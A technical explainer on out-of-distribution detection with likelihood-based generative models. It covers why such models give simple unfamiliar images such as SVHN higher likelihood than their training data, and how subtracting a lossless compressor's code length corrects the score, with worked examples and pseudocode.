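# Correcting generative-model likelihoods for input complexity with compression length

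## Why a generative model can find unfamiliar images more likely than its own training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a machine-learning model's training data (in-distribution) or from a different source (out-of-distribution). The task matters because a neural network returns an answer for any input. A classifier of handwritten digits will assign a photograph of a horse to one of its ten classes, possibly with high confidence, and with no sign to the user that the input is not a digit. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) describes a common setting in which an anonymous user sends a single input over the internet, and the operator must judge from that input alone whether to trust the model's prediction.

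One remedy is to train a second classifier on examples of both normal and anomalous inputs. This requires collecting anomalies beforehand, which Choi and colleagues consider a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary invents them. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed a method that needs no examples of anomalies, and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The method fits a probability density p(x) to the training inputs and flags any new input whose density is too low.

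A good argument supports the rule. Suppose that OOD inputs follow some density q(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no ranking catches more OOD inputs at a given rate of false alarms than ranking by the ratio q(x)/p(x). Nobody knows q in advance, but if it is uniform, the ratio is a constant divided by p(x), so the best ranking runs from the lowest p(x) to the highest. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this reasoning to Bishop and work it out in full. The argument's weak point is the assumption that q is uniform, because an image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like television static, and the unfamiliar images that a detector encounters in practice rarely do.

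### Models that give an image a likelihood

Bishop's rule could not be applied to images until deep generative models were developed. These neural networks learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new samples from it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the log-likelihood of the training examples, which is the logarithm of the probability or density the model gives them. Work on OOD detection uses four families of these models.

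Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++, go through an image in a fixed order and predict each value from the values before it. The probability of the image is the product of these predictions, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, so the log-likelihood is exact. Sampling is slow because the model generates the values one after another.

A normalizing flow passes the image x through an invertible function f to a vector z of the same size, which training pushes towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is again exact and has two terms:

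log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The second term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Most experiments on OOD detection with flows use Glow, a 2018 design.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) model each image as generated from a short hidden code. One network estimates the code from the image, and another reconstructs the image from the code. The probability of an image is an integral over all possible codes. This integral is too hard to compute, so VAE users instead compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the true log-likelihood.

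Diffusion models use a network trained to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image until only noise is left. They also provide a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Järve and colleagues instead solve a differential equation that gives the log-likelihood to any desired accuracy. Generative adversarial networks have no readily computable likelihood, so Bishop's rule does not apply to them.

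### Probability as code length

A log-likelihood is easier to interpret as a length. In an ideal code, an event of probability 2⁻ⁿ takes n bits to write down. Take a source that emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Give them the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can cut a stream of bits back into symbols without separators. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, in each case the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, and the average cost is

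½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per symbol.

The entropy of the four-symbol source is 1.75 bits per symbol, the smallest average code length possible for it. A code that wrongly treats the four symbols as equally likely uses 2 bits for each. The difference of 0.25 bits is the KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed per symbol when data from one distribution is coded with a code built for another.

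Real probabilities are seldom powers of two, but this adds very little to the length of the encoded message. *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (Townsend, 2021) gives the standard bound for arithmetic coding, which encodes a long sequence as one message. The message is at most about 2 bits longer than log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the whole sequence. Even a small image takes thousands of bits, so the excess is negligible. Negative log-likelihood in base 2 is therefore almost exactly the size, in bits, of the file that a compressor built on the model would produce, and Bishop's rule amounts to flagging images that this compressor needs many bits to encode.

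Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a flow gives a density over continuous values, so practitioners add uniform random noise to the pixels. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the average log-density on the noisy data is then a lower bound on the average log-probability that a matching discrete model gives the original pixels. Code lengths computed from the density therefore apply to the original pixels and are, if anything, slightly too long.

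To compare images of different sizes, researchers divide the code length by the number of values in the image and report bits per dimension. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets bits per dimension as the number of bits that a compressor based on the model would need for each colour value, whereas uncompressed storage uses 8.

### House numbers and photographs

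Experiments on OOD detection mostly use public image collections. Researchers train a model on one collection, then test whether it can distinguish those images from another collection's. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) used the twelve collections in the table, which gives their sizes before conversion to 32×32 colour images.

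| Dataset | Content | Original size | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32, colour | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar photographs, 100 classes | 32×32, colour | 60,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | 32×32, colour | 99,289 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 70,000 |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 28×28, grey | 70,000 |
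| Omniglot | Handwritten characters of 1,623 kinds | 105×105, grey | 32,460 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 178×218, colour | 182,732 |
| FaceScrub | Faces of 530 people | 300×300, colour | 91,712 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals, 200 classes | 64×64, colour | 100,000 |
| TrafficSign | German traffic signs of 43 kinds | 32×32, colour | 51,839 |
| Constant | One random colour over the whole image | 32×32, colour | 40,000 |
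| Noise | Every value random | 32×32, colour | 40,000 |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some animal and vehicle classes with CIFAR-10, so their content is not strictly out-of-distribution for a model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN has no such overlap, so it ought to be easy to detect as out-of-distribution.

In 2018 two groups found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to its own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.386 bits per dimension on the training images, 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Lower values mean higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap between the two test sets is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical SVHN image a density some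 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upward, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers. Choi and colleagues, working at the same time, got the same result with Glow.

The reversal also occurred with other pairs of datasets. Glow trained on FashionMNIST averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST test images and 1.833 on MNIST digits. A model trained on CelebA gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which TinyImageNet comes, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR sets. Nalisnick and colleagues also saw the reversal in PixelCNN and in a VAE. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because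 SVHN had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout.

But the effect occurs in only one direction. Glow trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to SVHN images, as Bishop's rule requires, and Glow trained on MNIST likewise assigned lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST images. The same architecture and pair of datasets can therefore give a working detector or a broken one, depending on which dataset the model was trained on, so testing only the direction that works will miss the failure.

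### Measuring the failure

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a higher score means "more likely OOD", the AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three OOD images score 2.1, 2.4 and 3.6 and three in-distribution images score 3.2, 3.5 and 3.9. The OOD image scores higher in two of the nine possible pairs (3.6 against 3.2 and 3.6 against 3.5), so the AUROC is 2/9, or about 0.22. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

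With negative log-likelihood as the score, Serrà and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.083 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, both with Glow and with PixelCNN++. This means that, given a random SVHN house number and a random CIFAR-10 photograph, the model assigns the photograph the lower likelihood about 92% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so the likelihood does carry information about the difference between the datasets, but it ranks them in the wrong order.

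Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would improve detection for this pair but make it much worse for others. The same Glow model had an AUROC of 1.000 on Noise, so the reversed rule would get every noise image wrong. The AUROC was 0.609 on TrafficSign and 0.621 on CelebA, a little better than chance when low likelihoods are flagged. No single likelihood threshold works for all of these datasets, whether it flags high or low values.

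Newer papers still describe the problem. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls it the likelihood paradox, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) treats the likelihood of a deep generative model as an unreliable sign of OOD data. The problem seems to occur mainly with images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) applied a plain threshold to a flow's likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. This reached a mean AUROC of 0.858, the best of the 14 methods they compared. They count a case as a true reversal only if most other detectors do clearly better on the same data. This is a sensible precaution, because on one dataset where the flow's AUROC fell below 0.5, most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5.

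### What a compressor can measure

In the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, a plain grey image had a lower code length than either dataset. Their CIFAR-10 model encoded it in only 0.589 bits per dimension. Such an image has a short description even without training on photographs, and an ordinary file compressor can measure how short.

Lossless compression encodes a file in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. The program gzip replaces repeated stretches of data with pointers to earlier occurrences. PNG, an image format, predicts each pixel from its neighbours and then compresses the prediction errors. Neither uses a training set; they exploit repetition and smoothness in whatever file they are given. They cannot shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, and random noise stays at about its full size.

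Compression programs approximate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. *Measuring complexity* (2019) gives two examples. The shortest program for the text "Hello, World!" probably just prints the text, and is about as long as the text itself. A short loop can print 10,000 alternating zeros and ones. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

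Kolmogorov complexity has one great drawback, which is that it is not computable. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, no program can take an arbitrary string, output its complexity and halt. What anyone can compute is an upper bound. A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is itself a program that outputs the original, so the shortest such program cannot be longer than the two combined. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states this for every compressor C:

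K(x) ≤ |C(x)| + c

Here K(x) is the complexity of x, |C(x)| is the length of the compressed file, and c is a constant for the unpacking program. For a small image, c may well be larger than the image, but it is the same for all images and so does not affect their order. The slack in |C(x)| is more serious because it differs from image to image. For example, a short program can print an image filled with the binary digits of π, but PNG will store it at nearly full size because the digits contain no pattern that PNG can exploit. A large compressed file may therefore mean that the image is complex, or only that it has a regularity the compressor did not capture.

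Serrà and colleagues proposed computing the bits per dimension that the generative model needs for an image minus the bits per dimension that a general-purpose compressor needs for it.

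## Checking whether complexity is driving the likelihood

Subtracting compressed length makes sense only if complexity is what distorts the likelihood, and a user can test this before applying the correction. The tests need a trained model, a lossless compressor and images from other sources. Serrà and colleagues ran four such tests, and later papers have added more.

### Ranking datasets by likelihood

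The easiest test is to average the log-likelihood within each of several datasets and see whether ranking the datasets by this average also ranks them by visual complexity. Serrà and colleagues computed these averages with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Mean log-likelihood (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.25 |
| Omniglot | −0.43 |
| MNIST | −0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.83 |
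| SVHN | −1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, training images | −2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | −2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.27 |
| CelebA | −2.42 |
| FaceScrub | −2.43 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.51 |
| TrafficSign | −2.51 |
| Noise | −8.22 |

The datasets ranked above CIFAR-10 contain single colours, grey images with large areas of empty black, and house numbers (SVHN). TinyImageNet and TrafficSign, near the bottom, have colourful pictures with busy backgrounds. Noise comes last at 8.22 bits per dimension, slightly more than the 8 bits that uncompressed storage takes. Overfitting can't explain the order, because the training and test images of CIFAR-10 are only 0.01 bits apart, while SVHN ranks above both by about 1 bit.

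Still, these datasets also differ in subject, colour and original size, so the ranking is only suggestive. A cleaner test changes the images' complexity and as little else as possible.

### Making the same images simpler or more complex

Serrà and colleagues divided images of uniform random noise into square blocks, replaced every pixel with the average of its block, and measured the log-likelihood of the resulting images under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Blocks one pixel wide leave the image unchanged, and blocks 32 pixels wide turn it into a single colour. The log-likelihood rose steadily as the block width increased through 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and it also did so under PixelCNN++.

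Averaging also lowers the contrast. The average of k × k independent values has a standard deviation k times smaller than that of a single value, so at k = 32 nearly every image is close to mid-grey. Copying one pixel over each block instead of averaging avoids this.

*The Signal in the Noise* contains a similar test on photographs. It compares CIFAR-10 test images with the copies in CIFAR-10-C, which are altered in 19 ways, so the subjects are the same on both sides. With a flow's likelihood as the score, the AUROC was 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.26 for motion blur, so a blurred photograph usually had a higher likelihood than an original. The AUROC was 1.00 for Gaussian noise and three other kinds of noise, so a noisy photograph almost always had a lower likelihood than an original. Both results are what we would expect if simpler images get higher likelihoods, because blurring removes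 detail and noise adds it.

If low complexity inflates the likelihood of SVHN, making SVHN more complex should undo the reversal. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and left the in-distribution images unchanged. They used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and raised the standard deviation σ of the noise from 0.001 to 0.02. The AUROC rose with σ and was close to 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01. If pixel values span a range of 1, a σ of 0.01 is only 2.55 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

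Even Gaussian noise with σ = 2.55 steps cancels nearly all of SVHN's advantage. The noise has an entropy of log₂(σ√(2πe)) bits per value, which is log₂(2.55 × 4.13), or about 3.4 bits. Adding independent noise to an image cannot give a total entropy below that of the noise, so no model can encode the noisy SVHN images in fewer than about 3.4 bits per dimension on average. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues needed only slightly more, 3.464 bits, for CIFAR-10 test images.

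Flattening an image to one colour destroys its content, as noise can, but Kim and Yoon point out that flattening can make the reversal worse. Loss of content alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of noise. They also tried a variant in which a pretrained image network measures how similar each input is to the training images, and less similar inputs receive stronger noise. The likelihood still ranked the inputs correctly when the flow received only the noise, without the image. The detection in this variant comes from the similarity measure, but the result confirms that the flow's likelihood follows the amount of randomness in its input.

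### Correlating likelihood with compressed length

A user can plot log-likelihood against compressed length, L(x), without altering any images. Pooling all their datasets, Serrà and colleagues found correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These ranges cover Glow and PixelCNN++, each with the PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF compressors. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit on compressed length accounts for 81–92% of the variance in log-likelihood for the CIFAR-10 models and 56–61% for the FashionMNIST models.

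These figures combine datasets as different as flat colours and pure noise. A few extreme groups can produce a strong correlation even when the two quantities are unrelated within each group, so a stricter test uses in-distribution data alone. *The Signal in the Noise* plots likelihood against PNG size for CIFAR-10 test images under a flow trained on CIFAR-10, and the dependence is still strong. The images with the highest likelihood were simple and had constant backgrounds. In the combined test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. The bias therefore affects in-distribution images too, and a detector that flags low likelihoods will tend to raise false alarms on detailed photographs.

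A strong correlation can still have large exceptions. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) made the same plot for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and found two kinds of artificial image that break the pattern. Single-colour images all compressed to almost the same length, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. Images with a repeating sequence of colours had compressed lengths from about 250 to 25,000, with little change in log-likelihood. Results were similar with other compressors and when taking the shortest of several compressed files. Natural images showed the usual strong correlation, so a plot containing only photographs would miss these exceptions.

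### Using compressed length as the detector

In their last test, Serrà and colleagues use L(x) as the OOD score, without a generative model. The table compares the AUROC of L(x) with that of negative log-likelihood, for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD dataset | Glow likelihood | PixelCNN++ likelihood | Compressed length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
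| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.356 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.643 | 0.452 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.483 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper attributes these lengths to PNG, but the corrected scores beside them match its FLIF scores elsewhere, so it is uncertain which compressor produced the lengths.

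On SVHN, the compressor's AUROC is almost the same as Glow's. Serrà and colleagues conclude that compressed length could replace the likelihood with almost the same result. That is true for the simple datasets and for noise, but less so for the datasets between them. Glow's likelihood has an AUROC 0.25 higher than compressed length on TrafficSign and 0.21 higher on CelebA. Traffic signs usually compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet both models tend to give them lower likelihoods. The models have evidently learned something about CIFAR-10 that file size does not capture, and the subtraction is meant to isolate it.

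### Brain recordings and tables

The same bias appears in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow on two-second segments from a hospital dataset. Each segment had 19 channels sampled 100 times per second, or 3,800 values. Completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods, and segments with high-amplitude artefacts had the lowest.

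Bomatter and Gouk then altered the test segments in controlled steps. A low-pass filter, which smooths a signal by removing its fast oscillations, gave an AUROC of 0.461 with a cutoff of 45 Hz, 0.246 at 30 Hz and 0.016 at 15 Hz. Smoother signals received higher likelihoods, much as with noise averaged over growing blocks. On a second hospital dataset, the AUROC at 15 Hz was 0.007. When they smoothed the signals by resampling instead, the likelihood became worse at detecting the change as the training set grew. They also shuffled the channels, which leaves each signal intact but assigns it to the wrong electrode, and the likelihood detected a full shuffle with an AUROC of 0.823. The likelihood can therefore detect some changes to EEG data, but it fails worst when a change makes the signal smoother.

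Tabular data rarely show the reversal. One of the two reasons Kim and colleagues give is that tables have fewer dimensions. If the unfamiliar data are slightly less random than the training data in every feature, each feature adds a little to the unfamiliar data's likelihood advantage, so the total can grow in proportion to the number of features. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for independent features and extend it to independent blocks of features.

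They also tested the idea on images by reducing each image to a set of roughly independent components and training a flow on those. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With CelebA as the training data, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. Using fewer components weakened the reversal but did not remove it. It also weakened detection in the direction that normally works, with the AUROC falling from 0.993 to 0.862 for a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-100.

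The other reason is that the columns of a table are less strongly correlated than the pixels of an image. Kim and colleagues measured this using intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. One standard estimate for CIFAR-10 is 11, about 0.4% of the 3,072 values in each image. This ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of values was at most 2% for the four image datasets and between 39% and 81% for four tabular examples. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow was not among the two best detectors, about 82% had a ratio below one half. That share is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other 19 datasets.

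For an ordinary table with a few dozen columns, the likelihood probably needs no correction. Kim and colleagues mention genomics data as an exception, because genomics tables can have very many columns or strong correlations between columns.

### Local pixel patterns

The experiments with pooling, blurring and added noise show that changing an image's complexity changes its likelihood, but not how. Complexity can't be the whole cause, since the single-colour images tested by Umapathi and colleagues differed enormously in likelihood at almost the same compressed length. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, with different implications for the subtraction.

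One explanation is that a model trained on photographs learns that neighbouring pixels have similar values. This is true of almost any image, so the model can also use it to predict the pixels of a house number. Two papers from 2020 traced the failure of flows to such patterns: *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, and *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, by Schirrmeister and colleagues. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, by Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), they found that the convolutional design of image flows leads them to focus on fine local detail and correlations between pixels, so any image with the same local detail gets a high likelihood.

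Umapathi and colleagues tested this in PixelCNN++ by removing parts of the network. Its outer layers work at full resolution, and its inner layers work at coarser resolutions, which lets them capture relations between distant parts of an image. They added an extra innermost stage with a resolution of 4×4 to a model trained on CIFAR-10. Removing this stage barely changed the likelihood of SVHN images but noticeably changed that of CIFAR-10 images. Removing the 8×8 and 16×16 stages caused larger drops. Among the network's shortcut connections, those at the full 32×32 resolution mattered most. The model evidently used long-range structure for familiar images and mainly local structure for unfamiliar ones.

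SVHN images are also simpler than CIFAR-10 images, so the removal experiment does not fully separate the two explanations. Another of their tests does this better, because turning an image upside down leaves the relations between neighbouring pixels intact and so should barely change its compressed length. A PixelCNN++ trained on CelebA still gave upside-down faces lower likelihoods than upright ones, while traffic signs had virtually the same likelihood either way up.

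If this explanation is right, the subtraction should work as long as the compressor uses the same local patterns as the model. PNG also predicts pixels from their neighbours, so subtracting its code length would remove most of what the model gains from local smoothness and leave the long-range structure specific to the training data, such as the arrangement of a face. The subtraction should fail where the compressor and the model use different patterns, as with the repeating colours. The subtraction should also matter more for some models than for others. When Umapathi and colleagues replaced 3×3 patches of CIFAR-10 images with random values, the log-likelihood fell by the largest percentage in PixelCNN++, less in Glow and least in a VAE.

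### Dense regions of latent space

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, look instead at where a flow sends simple images. They propose that the vector z for a simple image, its latent vector, lies closer to the centre of the flow's Gaussian, where the density is highest. Their hypothesis takes the form of an inequality, in which L(x) is again the compressed length:

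(ε² / K²) · (1 − P) ≤ c · exp(L(x))

P is the probability that the latent distribution assigns to a small ball of radius ε around z. K is the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances near that point, and c is a constant. As L(x) falls, the right-hand side shrinks, so P or K must rise for the inequality to hold. A higher P means z lies in a denser region, which raises log p(z). A higher K allows a larger determinant, the other term in a flow's log-likelihood. Osada and colleagues derive the inequality only for Gaussian data and otherwise base it on experiments.

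Osada and colleagues trained five flow designs on CIFAR-10 and tested them on pooled noise images and on CIFAR-10 photographs made simpler by pooling or more complex by adding noise. In every design and on both sets of images, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the centre. In the three designs whose determinant varies from image to image, the determinant also rose as the images became simpler. They argue that flow architecture cannot be the only cause of the reversal, since PixelCNN shows it too. This is not evidence against local patterns as a cause, because PixelCNN++ also depends on them.

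Their account also explains why the latent vectors of SVHN images lie about as far from the centre as those of CIFAR-10 images. Both lie at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55.4, as do nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. Osada and colleagues suggest that the SVHN vectors would lie much farther out because the images are unfamiliar, but that the images' simplicity brings them back in by about the same amount.

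If this is right, complexity acts through both terms of the log-likelihood, and the size of its effect depends on the flow. One bit of compressed length then need not correspond to one bit of likelihood, so subtracting L(x) with a fixed weight of 1 should correct too much in some cases and too little in others. Osada and colleagues therefore keep complexity as a separate variable. They fit a joint distribution to complexity and latent likelihood, and flag images whose combination of the two is unusual.

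### High density in a negligible volume

Models that give images of house numbers a high likelihood never generate them. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, so a model can give a region a very high density and still almost never sample from it if the volume is small enough.

They illustrate this with a model made of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. Suppose the first cloud is a thin disc, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The second is a needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. Even if the model draws from the needle only once in a thousand samples, the needle's peak density is still about ten times the disc's. The disc stands for the training data and the needle for simpler, unfamiliar data. The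 needle counts as simple because it has a low local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data can vary around a given point.

This explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. Data with a higher intrinsic dimension than the training data would take up a large volume, so a high density there would mean a high probability. The model would then generate such images, but it does not. Kamkari and colleagues regard local patterns as a complement to their account. In their view, the geometry allows thin regions of high density to exist, and shared local patterns explain why real OOD images fall inside them.

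Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than the training data, but the digits had lower estimated dimensions. Likelihood and estimated dimension together clearly separated the two datasets. The flow also gave its own generated samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. Because those samples come from the model itself, Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence against a poor fit to the training data as the cause of the high MNIST likelihoods.

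Compressed length is then only a proxy for intrinsic dimension, and one can be high when the other is low. Images made by changing the brightness of one fixed pattern of noise vary in a single direction, but each compresses badly. The subtraction should help when unfamiliar data are both low-dimensional and easy to compress. When unfamiliar data are more complex than the training data, their likelihood is usually low already and needs no correction. Subtracting their large L(x) lowers their scores more than it lowers the training data's, which makes them harder to detect.

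## Computing the corrected score step by step

Serrà and colleagues define the corrected score of an image x as

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − |C(x)| / d

Here p(x) is the probability or density that the trained model gives the image, |C(x)| is the length in bits of the losslessly compressed file, and d is the number of values in the image. The first term is the model's code length in bits per dimension, and the second is the compressed length L(x). A higher score means the image is more likely to be OOD. The subtraction makes sense only if both terms describe the same pixels in the same unit, and ensuring this takes most of the work.

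### From an image to a score

The first step is to convert every image to the size and bit depth of the model's training images. Serrà and colleagues resized everything to 32×32 pixels by bilinear interpolation and, for grey images, copied the single channel into all three colour channels. Every image then consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255.

Resizing an image can change its complexity, because enlarging a small image blurs it. *The Signal in the Noise* therefore shrinks the images in the higher-resolution dataset instead of enlarging those in the other. It cites a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Its high score apparently came almost entirely from the blur.

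The next step is to pass the image through the model, with the normalization the model requires, and take the negative log-likelihood of the whole image. Most software returns natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the result to bits, and dividing by d then gives bits per dimension. For a flow trained on pixels rescaled to a range of 1, adding 8 bits per dimension returns the result to the 0 to 255 scale.

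Flows are trained with random noise added to the pixels. Fresh noise at test time would give the same image a slightly different score on each run. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, instead added a constant equal to half a pixel step. In their preliminary experiments, this detected OOD images slightly better.

The next step is to compress the same array of 8-bit pixels, before any normalization. Serrà and colleagues used the PNG encoder in OpenCV, a free image-processing library, at its maximum compression level. Kim and Yoon also used this encoder in 2026. The size of the original file on disk should not be used instead, because that file may have a different resolution, contain metadata or come from a lossy format.

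The compressed length should exclude the bytes that every file of the format contains. A plain PNG file has 57 of them, for its signature, headers and checksums. That is 456 bits, or 0.148 bits per dimension for a 32×32 colour image and 0.58 for a 28×28 grey one. If all images have the same size, leaving these bytes in lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. It does affect comparisons across image sizes or against a fixed cutoff such as zero.

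Finally, divide the compressed length by the same d and subtract it from the model's term. In pseudocode:

```
d = height * width * channels       # 3,072 for 32×32 colour

function corrected_score(image):
    x = resize(image)               # whole numbers, 0 to 255
    nats = -log_likelihood(model, normalize(x))
    model_bits = nats / ln(2)       # whole image, 0-255 scale
    file = compress_lossless(x)     # x, not normalize(x)
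    check that decompress(file) equals x
    file_bits = 8 * (bytes(file) - header_bytes)
    return (model_bits - file_bits) / d
```

### Four worked cases

The next table applies the formula to four kinds of image. The model's code lengths come from the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The compressed lengths for SVHN and CIFAR-10 are the FLIF compressor's average rates from *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021), where FLIF is a baseline for the paper's own compressor.

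| Image | Model's code length | Compressed length | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0.589 | 0.065 (illustrative) | 0.52 |
| Uniform noise | 15.773 | at least 8 | at most 7.77 |
| SVHN, average | 2.389 | 2.93 | −0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 3.464 | 4.19 | −0.73 |

The figure for the constant image assumes that the compressed data take up 25 bytes without the header, which is 200 bits, or 0.065 bits per dimension. The model uses few bits for this image, but the compressor uses far fewer, so the score is positive. Other colours can score very differently, since the log-likelihoods that Umapathi and colleagues measured for single-colour images spanned more than 6 per dimension. Even if the model used almost no bits for a colour, the score would be close to zero, which is still higher than the CIFAR-10 average.

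Uniform noise has an entropy of 8 bits per value, so its compressed length cannot average less than that. A compressor can come close to 8 bits by storing the pixels unchanged, but this Glow model uses almost twice as many. Serrà and colleagues report only 8.22 bits for their PixelCNN++, so the score would be at most 0.22. Noise would still rank as more unfamiliar than CIFAR-10 photographs, which score −1.98 (2.21 bits from the same model minus 4.19 from FLIF).

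The correction was meant to fix cases like SVHN. The model encodes SVHN images in 1.08 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images, but FLIF encodes them in 1.26 fewer. Subtracting FLIF's code length from the model's therefore reverses the order, making SVHN's score 0.19 higher than CIFAR-10's. Both scores are negative because the trained model encodes both datasets in fewer bits than FLIF does, so a cutoff at zero would accept the average SVHN image as familiar.

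Differences between published rates could cancel a margin as small as 0.19. *Integer Discrete Flows and Lossless Compression* (2019) gives 4.37 bits for FLIF on CIFAR-10, while Zhang and colleagues give 4.19. The two PNG rates for CIFAR-10 are closer, at 5.89 and 5.87. But Zhang and colleagues also list 5.68 bits for PNG on SVHN. With PNG, SVHN would score −3.29 and CIFAR-10 −2.41, which puts the two datasets in the wrong order.

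The SVHN figure for PNG is probably too high. The other three compressors in the same comparison use 1.26 to 1.57 fewer bits for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, while the reported saving for PNG is only 0.19. Three groups that measured PNG sizes themselves also found that the corrected score ranks this pair correctly, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.82. Anyone applying the method should compress all the images with one program and the same settings, rather than take rates from different papers.

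### Errors that change the result

Forgetting to convert natural logarithms to base 2 is an easy mistake to miss because the scores still look plausible. The mistake shrinks the model's term to 69% of its proper size but doesn't change L(x). This ranks inputs as if the user had subtracted 1.44 times L(x), so the score overcorrects for complexity.

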